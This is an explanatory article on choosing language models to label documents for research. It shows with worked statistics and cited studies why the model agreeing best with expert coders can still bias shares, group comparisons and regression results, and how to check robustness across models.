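# Why the language model that agrees best with experts can still give biased results, and how to check that a finding does not depend on the model

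## How is a language model chosen for a large assessment?

Social scientists increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read documents. For example, a political scientist may have half a million speeches from a parliament and want to know whether debate there has become ruder over thirty years. Trained coders can label a few hundred of the speeches, and a language model can label the rest at little cost. A study that uses a model in this way, for far more items than experts could handle, is a *large assessment*. Computer scientists use the same method when they have one language model act as a "judge" and score another's answers.

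Researchers usually study a quantity computed from all the labels together, rather than the label on any single speech. This quantity, called the *downstream result*, could be the share of uncivil speeches, its trend, the gap between two parties, or a regression coefficient. Expert labels are not available for the whole collection, so researchers test several models on a small part that experts have labeled, then label the collection with the model that comes closest to the experts.

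### The usual procedure

The researcher first defines the construct, the concept the study measures, in a codebook, which explains which texts fall under each label, which do not, and how to treat borderline cases. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2026), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, had research assistants label a sample independently, discuss their disagreements and start again, until they agreed on a fresh sample at the first attempt. The assistants then wrote the guidelines. On all six tasks in the comparison, GPT-4o's labels agreed more closely with human labels under these guidelines than under guidelines drafted in one go. The comparison somewhat favours the refined guidelines, because the human labels also followed them.

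Experts, who may be specialists or trained coders, then apply the codebook to a sample of the documents. Their labels are the *expert labels*, and the items labeled by both the experts and the model form the *validation sample*, which is usually small. Cheng and colleagues regard 100 to 200 documents as enough for most tasks, while McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, suggest a few hundred, spread across the categories.

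Several candidate models now label the same sample. Each candidate is a model together with a prompt, the written instruction that contains the codebook. The prompt may include worked examples ("few-shot") or none ("zero-shot"), may tell the model to play an expert, or may ask it to reason step by step. These choices can matter a great deal. McLaren and colleagues tested six models with downloadable weights, released in 2024 and 2025, on four political science tasks. On a task about how near or distant speakers make climate change seem, Llama 3.1's F1 score (explained below) fell from 0.57 to 0.23 when the prompt cast it as an expert political scientist. They advise comparing models first, with a plain prompt, and adjusting the prompt afterwards. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes the opposite order, choosing the best of three prompts and then comparing three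 models.

The researcher ranks the candidates by *agreement*, meaning how closely a model's labels match the expert labels item by item. The top-ranked model then labels the full collection, and the researcher calculates the downstream result from those labels. Each time someone rewords a prompt to raise the score, the prompt becomes better fitted to the documents used for scoring, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Before labelling the full collection, careful researchers therefore score the final set-up once on a test sample that played no part in the choice, as McLaren and colleagues recommend.

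Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide a recent example in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, which assesses how well computational linguistics papers report their human evaluations. They coded 284 of about 1,900 papers by hand. To choose a model for the rest, they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini with identical prompts on 26 hand-coded papers, and picked GPT-4o-mini because it matched the human answers most often. They then checked it on 125 more hand-coded papers and reported its results only for questions on which it matched the humans more than 75% of the time. They also kept the hand-coded results as their main findings, a precaution the procedure does not require.

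### Measuring agreement

Suppose experts and a model have each labelled the same 100 speeches as civil or uncivil. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many speeches received each combination of expert label and model label.

| | Model: uncivil | Model: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: uncivil | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Experts: civil | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of speeches on which the model and the experts agree, (14 + 70) / 100, or 84%. *Precision* is the share of the model's "uncivil" labels that the experts confirm, 14 / 24, or 0.58. *Recall* is the share of the experts' uncivil speeches that the model finds, 14 / 20, or 0.70. The *F1* score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.64. Researchers often compute F1 for each label and take the unweighted average, called *macro-F1*.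 The civil speeches have an F1 of 0.90, so macro-F1 is 0.77.

Accuracy overstates how well a model performs when one label is rare. A program that called every speech civil would be 80% accurate here but would find no incivility. In the climate task that McLaren and colleagues used, 89.2% of sentences don't mention environmental impacts, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about nine times in ten.

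*Cohen's kappa* deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the model and the experts assigned labels at random, each at their own usual rate. They would both label 0.20 × 0.24 = 4.8% of speeches "uncivil" and 0.80 × 0.76 = 60.8% "civil", so they would agree on 65.6% of speeches. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.53. The program that labels every speech "civil" has a kappa of zero.

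*Krippendorff's alpha* follows the same idea but works with disagreement, and it can handle more than two coders:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For alpha, the expected disagreement comes from pooling all 200 labels, 44 uncivil and 156 civil. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ 34.5% of the time. The model and the experts differ on 16% of speeches, so alpha is 1 − 0.16 / 0.345, or 0.54. The choice of measure also reflects whether the human labels are assumed to be correct. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) explains that precision, recall and F1 take the human labels as the truth, while alpha can treat the model and the humans as two raters of equal weight.

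The correction for chance makes a large difference. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Pairs of coders agreed 88% of the time on whether a text dealt with fiscal policy, and alpha was 0.73. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text raised commercial issues, a label they seldom used, but alpha was only 0.37.

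Chance-corrected measures become unstable when a label is very rare. If experts mark three documents in 100 and the model finds two of them without false alarms, kappa is 0.80. Missing one more document lowers kappa to 0.49, which makes the model look mediocre instead of strong.

For scores on a scale, such as essay grades, researchers use *correlation* or a weighted kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones. Correlation shows whether the model puts the items in roughly the right order and spacing. A constant shift doesn't affect it, so a model that marks every essay one point too low can still correlate perfectly with the experts.

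### Errors that do not average out

The model in the table made sixteen mistakes. It labelled ten civil speeches as uncivil and six uncivil speeches as civil, so it puts the share of uncivil speeches at 24%, where the experts put it at 20%. This is *prediction bias*, error that runs more in one direction than the other and so does not average out over many items. Labelling half a million speeches instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the four-point error.

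Two models can make about the same number of mistakes but be biased in opposite directions, so a total error rate gives little information about the direction of bias. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models whether replies in an online forum had changed the original poster's mind, and compared the answers with what the posters had declared. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was wrong in 45.6% of cases and GLM-4.7 in 44.3%. Half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, but one can calculate from the paper's results that Gemini would put that share near 80% and GLM near 33%. The example only illustrates the problem, since neither model agreed with the posters well enough to be chosen for this task.

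*Bias correction* uses expert labels on a random subset to remove the average error of the model's labels. If the 100 speeches were a random sample, the researcher could subtract the four extra points from the model's figure for the whole collection, though this would add some uncertainty.

A constant bias does less harm to a comparison than *differential error*, whose rate or direction differs between the groups, periods or conditions being compared. If a model overstates incivility by four points every year, the trend is still right. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, give an example of differential error in a model that searches patients' records for allergic reactions to a new antibiotic. If it misses more reactions among patients who took the new drug than among those who took the old one, the new drug will look safer than it is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy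 Research* (2026) cites a formal result by Ludwig and colleagues that a regression on model labels gives wrong results whenever the errors correlate with the variables in it, even if the errors are small on average.

A validation sample can easily miss some of the years a study compares, as happened in the study by Mei and colleagues. They report that the share of papers using both humans and a model to judge the same qualities went from 4% at one conference in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. But their hand-coded papers all come from 2024 and 2025, so the check on 125 of them gives no direct evidence on whether the model is equally accurate on papers from 2023.

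A *model-specific artefact* is a finding that results from one model's errors and that another competent model would not reproduce. For example, one model's labels might show a rise in incivility in speeches after an election that disappears when a different, equally accurate model labels them. *Shared error* is error that several models make on the same items and in the same direction. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, measured this overlap in a set of political tweets labelled civil or uncivil. GPT-5.5-mini, Gemma 4, Llama and two set-ups of Mistral all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about one in ten. Because there were only two possible labels, they all gave the same wrong label to each of these tweets.

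### Three questions behind one score

People often use a high agreement score to answer three separate questions: whether the model is the best candidate, whether it is good enough for the job, and whether the finding would hold with a different model.

The score bears most directly on which candidate is best, and researchers have good reason to compare candidates this way, because reputation is a poor guide. In the comparison by McLaren and colleagues, a different model led on each of the four tasks, and the gap between the best and the worst could exceed 0.15 in F1. Cheng and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on nine tasks from management research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each did best on three tasks, GPT-4o on two and o3-mini on one. A researcher who skipped the test could easily choose a poor model. Small differences are less reliable, though. An accuracy of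 84% on 100 documents has a standard error of nearly four points, so a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance. Which model is best also depends on which mistakes matter. In the tweet data, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the language model with the highest overall score, GPT-5.5-mini, missed 47% of the uncivil tweets but only 16% of the civil ones, while the lower-ranked Gemma 4 caught more of the uncivil tweets and did worse on the civil ones.

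Judging whether the top-ranked model is good enough requires a standard from outside the ranking. Cheng and colleagues set a target of κ ≥ 0.5, which the best model missed in three of their nine tasks, scoring 0.47 for toxic language, 0.43 for the intent behind utterances in customer service dialogues and 0.37 for types of emotional connection in product descriptions. Another common standard is agreement between humans. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports agreement of 0.794 between the best model, R1, and human annotators, compared with 0.872 among the annotators themselves. The paper fairly describes this as approaching human performance, but no general rule sets how large a gap a study can tolerate.

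Recent models often agree with human coders about as well as the coders agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 models, from Mistral 7B of 2024 to GPT-5.5 of April 2026, on their 14 tasks. Where human coders agreed relatively well (an average alpha of 0.61), every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. Where the coders' average alpha was only 0.28, the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. This is probably the best reason to regard model labelling as a legitimate method. The comparison is lenient, since the three coders were the paper's authors, doctoral students who had no training on the tasks and did not reconcile their readings. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably set a higher standard. Expert labels can also be wrong, which limits what any agreement score can establish.

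Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "robustness" to mean whether a finding would survive a change of model. One model's agreement score cannot establish this, because robustness depends on what other models would have produced on the full collection. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *What Users Cannot See* by having both Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 score about 9,000 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to people in distress. Each judge agreed substantially with clinically trained raters on a sample of 60 replies (weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72). The two judges also gave the same direction for every main comparison, including the finding that GPT-5.6 endorses a user's view of events more when told to act as a friend and less when told to act as a therapist. In contrast, Yang and Wang found that the result depended on the model when they relabelled the news reports behind a published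 study of Russian state television. With some models, they recovered the original finding that the broadcaster tends to credit officials with good economic news. With others, the labels pointed the opposite way, towards officials taking the blame for bad news.

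## How can the model with the highest agreement give the most biased result?

Agreement measures how many mistakes a model makes, not how far the mistakes in one direction cancel those in the other. A model that makes few mistakes can therefore still give a biased estimate of a share if most of them go in the same direction.

### A worked example

A model that sorts speeches into civil and uncivil can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a civil speech that the model labels uncivil, and a *false negative* is an uncivil speech that it misses. If the expert labels are correct, accuracy over N speeches is

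accuracy = 1 − (false positives + false negatives) / N

The model's count of uncivil speeches consists of those it found plus the false positives. The true count consists of those it found plus the false negatives. Subtracting the true count from the model's count and dividing by N gives

error in the estimated share = (false positives − false negatives) / N

Accuracy therefore falls with the sum of the two kinds of mistake, while the error in the share depends on their difference.

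Suppose 200 of 1,000 speeches are uncivil. Model A misses 60 of them but never labels a civil speech uncivil. Model B misses 50 and also labels 50 civil speeches uncivil.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil speeches found | 140 | 150 |
| Uncivil speeches missed | 60 | 50 |
| Civil speeches labelled uncivil | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
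| Estimated share of uncivil speeches | 14% | 20% |
| Error in the share | −6 points | 0 |

A researcher who follows the usual procedure will choose Model A, which scores higher on every measure, and will report that 14% of speeches are uncivil when the true figure is 20%. Model B makes 40 more mistakes, but its false positives and false negatives cancel out, so it gives the correct percentage. Model A is still the better choice for someone who wants a list of uncivil speeches to read, because every speech it labels uncivil is uncivil.

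Kappa and F1 are no better guides to bias than accuracy is. Three models could each make 60 mistakes on these speeches, and so be 94% accurate, but give different estimates of the share that are uncivil. Model A, with 60 misses, gives an estimate of 14%, and has a kappa of 0.79 and an F1 score of 0.82. A second model, with 30 misses and 30 false positives, gives 20%, with a kappa of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.85. A third, with 60 false positives and no misses, gives 26%, with a kappa of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.87. Both measures are highest for the third model, which overstates incivility by six points.

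High accuracy does limit the bias, because the error in a share can't exceed the proportion of documents the model mislabels. A model with 94% accuracy can be off by at most six percentage points. Model A is as biased as its accuracy allows. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) proves a more general version for economists. A cap on the size of a model's errors also caps the error in the downstream result, but the result can still be meaningfully wrong within that cap.

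Modest accuracy leaves room for large errors in a category's estimated share. If a model puts 60% of documents into the right one of eight categories, its estimate of a single category's share can be off by as much as 40 percentage points, as Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2023) point out in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*.

There is usually no reason to expect a model's mistakes to cancel out. Jerzak and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Losing an important email annoys people more than seeing some spam, so designers make filters cautious about marking mail as spam. Even when the filter works as intended, the share of mail in the spam folder is a biased estimate of the share that is spam. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, had already described this mismatch between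 classifying individual documents well and estimating the proportion in a category.

Cautious models like Model A occur in practice. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two candidate judges on 1,000 items, 200 of them positive. The more cautious judge raised no false alarms but found only 40 of the positives, while the other found 50 and raised 20 false alarms. The cautious judge is more accurate (84% against 83%), but its labels put the share of positives at 4%, compared with 7% for the other judge and a true share of 20%. Neither judge is fit to estimate the share, and choosing the more accurate one makes the estimate worse.

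### More documents do not help

Labelling more documents reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. If a researcher applies Model A to 100 randomly chosen speeches, the standard error of the estimated share is about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 21%, which includes the true value of 20%. With 1,000 speeches, the interval narrows to about 12% to 16%, which excludes the true value. With 100,000 speeches, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points and the interval is 13.8% to 14.2%.

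Because the usual formula for a confidence interval treats the labels as correct, extra documents only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The same thing happens in regressions. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate and ran a logistic regression on them. The 95% confidence interval contained the true coefficient in only 40% of runs, instead of the expected 95%.

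### The same model on a different collection

Model B has no bias on the 1,000 speeches, but only because of how many of them are uncivil. To see why, it helps to replace counts of mistakes with rates. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the proportion of civil speeches that the model labels uncivil. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the proportion of uncivil speeches that it misses. If p is the true share of uncivil speeches, false positives make up FPR × (1 − p) of the collection and false negatives make up FNR × p, so

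bias = FPR × (1 − p) − FNR × p

Model A has an FPR of zero and an FNR of 60/200, or 0.30. Model B has an FPR of 50/800, or 0.0625, and an FNR of 50/200, or 0.25. At p = 0.20, Model B's two terms are both 0.05, so they cancel. The next table shows the results each model would give for collections with other shares of uncivil speeches, if its error rates stayed the same.

| True share | Model A reports | Model A's bias | Model B reports | Model B's bias |
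|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | −1.5 points | 9.7% | +4.7 points |
| 20% | 14% | −6 points | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 35% | −15 points | 40.6% | −9.4 points |

In the collection where 5% of speeches are uncivil, the ranking by bias reverses. Model B's estimate is nearly double the true figure, while Model A's is only 1.5 percentage points off. Yet Model B's accuracy rises from 90% to about 93%, because this collection has more civil speeches, which it labels best. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would think the model had improved.

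Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias changes direction when the true share p equals FPR / (FPR + FNR). Below that point a model overstates the share, and above it the model understates it. For Model B the point is exactly 20%. Lee and colleagues apply this to language models that judge other models' answers. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overrate any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrate any model above it, so weak and strong models will look closer in accuracy than they are.

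False positives matter most for rare labels, because almost every document lacks the label and could wrongly receive it. *AuAu* (2026) notes that in tests for authoritarian attitudes in language models, a high false positive rate inflates the measured amount of authoritarianism. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found this pattern when they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2, all now old, on interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their children. Many of the 19 labels were rare, and all three models applied most of the labels too often, some more than others. Trained sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but in GPT-3.5's labels the ratio was about 3. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the same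 arithmetic applies to any model that produces false positives.

A change in prevalence can also distort a trend within one collection. Suppose incivility quadrupled over thirty years, from 5% to 20%. Model A's estimates would also quadruple, from 3.5% to 14%. Model B's would only about double, from 9.7% to 20%, even though its estimate for the final year is exactly right.

Validation samples can also give a misleading picture of bias, because researchers often include extra documents from rare categories to measure performance on them. In a sample of 100 civil and 100 uncivil speeches, Model B would miss 25 uncivil speeches and mislabel about six civil ones, so it would seem to understate incivility by about nine percentage points, even though it has no bias in the original collection. Researchers can use the error rates from such a sample to learn about the full collection, but not the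 raw balance of mistakes.

All of this assumes that the error rates are the same in every collection. They may well differ, for instance if incivility was more subtle in earlier decades, and then the bias on a new collection could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts from the old rates.

### Comparing groups

Many studies compare groups rather than estimate a single share, and one might hope that a model's bias would cancel out in the comparison. Under the favourable assumption that the model has the same error rates in both groups, it cancels only in part. The share a model reports is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall and equals 1 − FNR. Subtracting one group's reported share from the other's gives

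reported difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

Collot and colleagues use this result to argue that TPR − FPR, known as *Youden's J*, is what matters in a judge that compares models. It is 0.70 for Model A and 0.69 for Model B. If 30% of one party's speeches and 10% of another's are uncivil, the true gap is 20 points, but the measured gap would be 14.0 points with Model A and 13.8 with Model B. So Model A is very slightly better at measuring the gap, although it is much worse at estimating the overall share of the original speeches. Both models shrink the gap by about three tenths, which statisticians call *attenuation*. Attenuation can hide a real difference, but it can't reverse one as long as the model does better than chance.

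Differential error removes that protection. Suppose the government and the opposition each gave 500 of the 1,000 speeches, and 120 of the government's and 80 of the opposition's were uncivil. The true shares are then 24% and 16%, a gap of eight percentage points. Model A misses 60 uncivil speeches, and the gap it estimates depends on how many of those came from each side.

| Speeches missed (government / opposition) | Government share | Opposition share | Reported gap |
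|---|---|---|---|
| 36 / 24 | 16.8% | 11.2% | 5.6 points |
| 10 / 50 | 22% | 6% | 16 points |
| 50 / 10 | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| 60 / 0 | 12% | 16% | −4 points |

When the model misses 30% of each side's uncivil speeches, the gap shrinks to 70% of its true size, as expected. In the other three rows, the gap doubles, disappears and changes sign. The confusion matrix for the full set of 1,000 speeches is the same in all four rows, so accuracy, kappa, F1 and any other score computed from it are also the same.

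Differential error can bias results even when it is slight. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) studied Perspective, a widely used classifier for toxic comments that predates the use of chatbots for labelling. On 448,000 comments from news sites, its accuracy was 92% and its F1 was 0.79. It was somewhat more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, though the correlation was only 0.12. In a regression that predicted toxicity from likes and identity disclosure, likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels but no detectable effect with human labels.

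*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two language models used as judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, ranked two smaller models in the wrong order. The judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it was 12.7 points less accurate according to Mistral Large's marks and 11.5 points less accurate according to Gemma 4's. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

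The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. Mistral Large's TPR − FPR was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A judge so close to chance on one model should not pass a careful validation, so the biology result is an extreme case. The mathematics result is harder to dismiss because the judges did moderately well on both models (TPR − FPR between 0.40 and 0.67). The two models were almost tied, but the judges' marks still put Gemma 3 about four to five points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

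### What an unbiased regression requires

A regression on model labels extends the same logic to many groups or to continuous variables. Every model label equals the true label plus an error, which is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. In a linear regression with the label as the outcome, these two parts simply add up. Ludwig and colleagues state the result, which econometricians have known since the 1990s:

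coefficient from model labels = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the errors on the same variables

The final row of the table above shows how this works. Model A misses 60 of 500 government speeches, so its error averages −12 points for the government, while its error for the opposition averages zero. This lowers the gap from its true value of eight points to the reported −4.

The model's average error should therefore be zero at every value of the explanatory variables. Yang and Wang write this condition as E[e | X] = 0, where e is the model's error and X stands for the explanatory variables, such as party, year or speech length. An average error of zero over the whole collection is not enough, because errors of +5 points for one party and −5 for the other also average zero. A constant error, though, would not distort comparisons between groups. Egami and colleagues think real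 labels rarely meet the condition.

When the label is yes or no, equal error rates are not enough to meet the condition, although Yang and Wang explain it as a requirement that error rates be the same across groups, and the same for true positives and true negatives. The average error in a group is FPR × (1 − p) − FNR × p, which changes with p, the group's true share of yes labels. If the groups really differ, their average errors will usually differ too, even when the model has the same error rates in every group, and this causes attenuation.

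In a linear regression with a single explanatory variable, errors unrelated to anything else in the study shrink the estimated effect, which is called attenuation. With several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression, even such random errors can push a coefficient away from zero. Errors that vary with the other variables can push it in any direction. Some researchers assume that errors always shrink effects, and conclude that a significant effect must be real and probably larger than it looks. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call this a widespread misconception.

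### Three simulated annotators

Yang and Wang built a simulation to show that accuracy is a poor guide to the bias in a coefficient. Building on their antibiotic example, they simulated 10,000 patients, about half of whom receive the new drug. A logistic model sets each patient's chance of a reaction from the drug and one other variable. The drug's true coefficient is 1.0, so the odds of a reaction are about 2.7 times as high with the new drug for otherwise similar patients.

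Three artificial annotators then label the records. Annotator 1 flips 15% of all labels at random, so its errors are equally likely in both groups of patients. Annotators 2 and 3 make fewer mistakes, but they miss far more reactions in one group than in the other. Yang and Wang run the same logistic regression on each set of labels.

| | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
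| Annotator 1 | Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Annotator 2 | Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of reactions in the comparison group | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Annotator 3 | Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of reactions in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Annotators 2 and 3 are almost equally accurate, yet Annotator 2 makes the new drug look much safer than it is and Annotator 3 makes it look more dangerous. The estimated odds of a reaction on the new drug are about 1.4 times those for other patients with Annotator 2, and about 4.2 times with Annotator 3. About 50% of patients on the new drug actually have a reaction, compared with about 30% of the others. Annotator 2 finds reactions in about 37% and 30%, so most of the difference disappears. Annotator 3 finds them in about 48% and 21%, so the difference grows.

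Annotator 3 has the highest accuracy of the three, so the usual procedure would select it. But its coefficient is off by 0.43, slightly more than the 0.38 of the careless Annotator 1, whose errors are random. Annotator 2's coefficient is off by 0.63. Annotator 1's estimate is therefore clearly better than Annotator 2's but only slightly better than Annotator 3's, and it is still poor. More strikingly, two annotators with nearly the same score err in opposite directions.

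Yang and Wang chose these error rates as an illustration, and a model that misses 25% of reactions in one group and 1% in the other may be unusual. The simulation proves that a highly accurate model can produce a large bias, but it can't show how common such biases are. So they also used real models to relabel the data of two published studies.

A validation sample would reveal differences this large if someone calculated error rates separately for the two groups. In a random sample of 200 patients, about 50 on the new drug and about 30 in the comparison group would have had a reaction. Annotator 2 would miss 12 or 13 of the 50 and probably none of the 30, a pattern that a single accuracy figure would not show. Smaller differences are harder to detect. If an annotator missed 10% of reactions in the new-drug group and 5% in the comparison group, the same sample would contain about five misses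 in the first group and one or two in the second, which could easily be chance.

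## Do higher agreement scores mean less bias in real studies?

The examples above show that a model can agree well with experts and still bias a finding. To learn how often this happens, researchers take a published study in which humans labelled every document, have several language models label the same documents, and repeat the analysis with each model's labels. If higher agreement meant less bias, the models that agree best with the human coders would also give results closest to the original.

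These tests suggest a qualified yes. In the largest of them, models with higher agreement led to fewer wrong conclusions because they missed or reversed fewer real effects. But strong models produced false effects about as often as weak ones.

Until recently, few researchers had looked for the problem. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models as coders or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the models, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 disregarded validation. The papers that did validate mostly relied on simple performance scores. Only four of the 93 mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in the later analysis. The review covers the advice available to researchers, and applied studies may have been more or less careful than that advice.

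### Equal accuracy, different findings

Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, relabelled 2,459 replies to YouTube news videos. Boukes had used human labels of these replies in a 2024 study of whether people discuss the news differently under satirical videos than under ordinary ones. The new study used GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, each with five prompts. One prompt was the original codebook, two reworded it, and one changed only its punctuation. The fifth came from instructions that another research team had written for crowd workers.

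The paper gives its fullest results for one label, whether a reply is rational. Every combination of model and prompt it lists had an accuracy of 84% or 85%, except three that used Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the combinations differed widely in how many replies they labelled rational. Only four, all using Llama 3.3 70B, gave a share that did not differ significantly from the human coders'. GPT-4o and Qwen labelled too few replies rational with every version of the codebook, while the crowd-worker prompt led the models to label more replies rational.

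Accuracy was a weak test here because one of the two labels applied to fewer than a fifth of the replies (calculated from the published scores). Macro-F1 separated the set-ups better, with scores from 0.45 to 0.73.

The set-ups also changed the finding. Replies to satire were not significantly more or less rational than replies to ordinary news according to the human labels, but they appeared more rational with the labels from every model. In most set-ups, the correlation differed significantly from the one from the human labels. The exceptions were the set-ups with the crowd-worker prompt, even though that prompt gave the wrong share of rational replies.

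Stolwijk and colleagues then tested whether the usual practice of choosing the set-up with the highest F1 would have reduced the bias. They measured bias as the gap between the correlations obtained from a model's labels and from human labels, adjusted to be comparable across the five concepts in the original study. Across all the concepts together, F1 and bias were not significantly related. Within single concepts, including rationality, a higher F1 appeared to go with more bias, so choosing the top-scoring set-up would have made the result worse.

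The evidence for that last finding is limited. The paper is an extended abstract built on one earlier study, it shows the pattern within concepts only in graphs, without coefficients, and its 20 set-ups come from only four models. For rationality, the pattern may also have a simple explanation. The human labels show little or no difference between satire and ordinary news. A model that labelled replies at random would show no difference either, so it would look unbiased despite its very low F1. A better model could look more biased if it recognised rationality fairly well but treated satirical material slightly differently.

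Stolwijk and colleagues also checked whether the 20 set-ups erred independently. All 20 gave the same label as the human coders on about 20% of replies. If each had been 85% accurate and had erred independently, this would have happened on only about 4% of replies (0.85 to the power of 20). Some replies were evidently easy for every model. On others, many set-ups disagreed with the human label together. At least 13 of the 20 matched the human label on only about 80% of replies, whereas with independent errors at least 13 would have matched it on nearly every reply.

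To see what kind of error would produce this pattern, they simulated four groups of 20 annotators, each 85% accurate. Two groups deviated at random from the human labels, and two from the label that most of the real set-ups had chosen. In each pair, one group could make errors on any reply and the other only on replies outside the easy 20%. The group that matched the pattern best got the easy replies right and deviated at random from the models' majority label on the rest.

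The models therefore seem to share some errors, which a researcher can't remove by choosing among them. The simulation probably overstates how many errors different models share, because it includes each model with five wordings of the prompt, and a model is likely to repeat its mistakes when the wording changes. Still, models from different developers make some of the same errors. For example, five set-ups all mislabelled the same 298 tweets in the data used by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera.

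### Similar scores, different mistakes

A researcher's choice of model can affect the results because models don't all make the same errors. Yang and Wang measured how often models gave different answers on two tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Among models that each answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, any two gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% on GPQA.

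For comparison, if two models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, exactly one would be right on 42% of questions. So strong models probably share many mistakes, but far from all of them.

Yang and Wang also relabelled the texts behind two published studies, because disagreement on quiz questions is not evidence of bias in a finding. They used eight models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

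One study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Trained graders scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and their scores for the social studies essays gave an estimated effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave estimates from 0.19 (Olmo 3 7B) to 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B). All eight estimates were positive and statistically significant, so using any of the models would have led to the correct conclusion that the programme helped. But anyone weighing the programme's benefits against its cost would have used a figure between 20% and 57% too low.

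Gpt-oss-120B agreed best with the human graders, with a correlation of 0.73, but it did not come closest to their result. It gave a smaller effect than Gemma, whose correlation was 0.65.

Random error in the scores explains part of the shortfall, because it makes effects expressed in standard deviations, the usual scale, look smaller. If a model's errors were unrelated to who took part in the programme, its estimate would be roughly 0.44 times its correlation with the human scores. That gives 0.32 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.29 for Gemma. Gemma's actual estimate was higher, at 0.35, so Gemma may have come closest partly because it scored participants' essays slightly too high relative to other pupils' essays, which offset some of the shrinkage.

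In the other study, on Russian state television, crowd workers had labeled whether news reports attributed economic events to Russian officials. With their labels, the probability of such an attribution was about 0.24 higher for good news than for bad news. Labels from gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B also showed a significant difference in that direction, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B showed one in the opposite direction. Gemma had come closest to the human result in the first study, so a model's record on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another.

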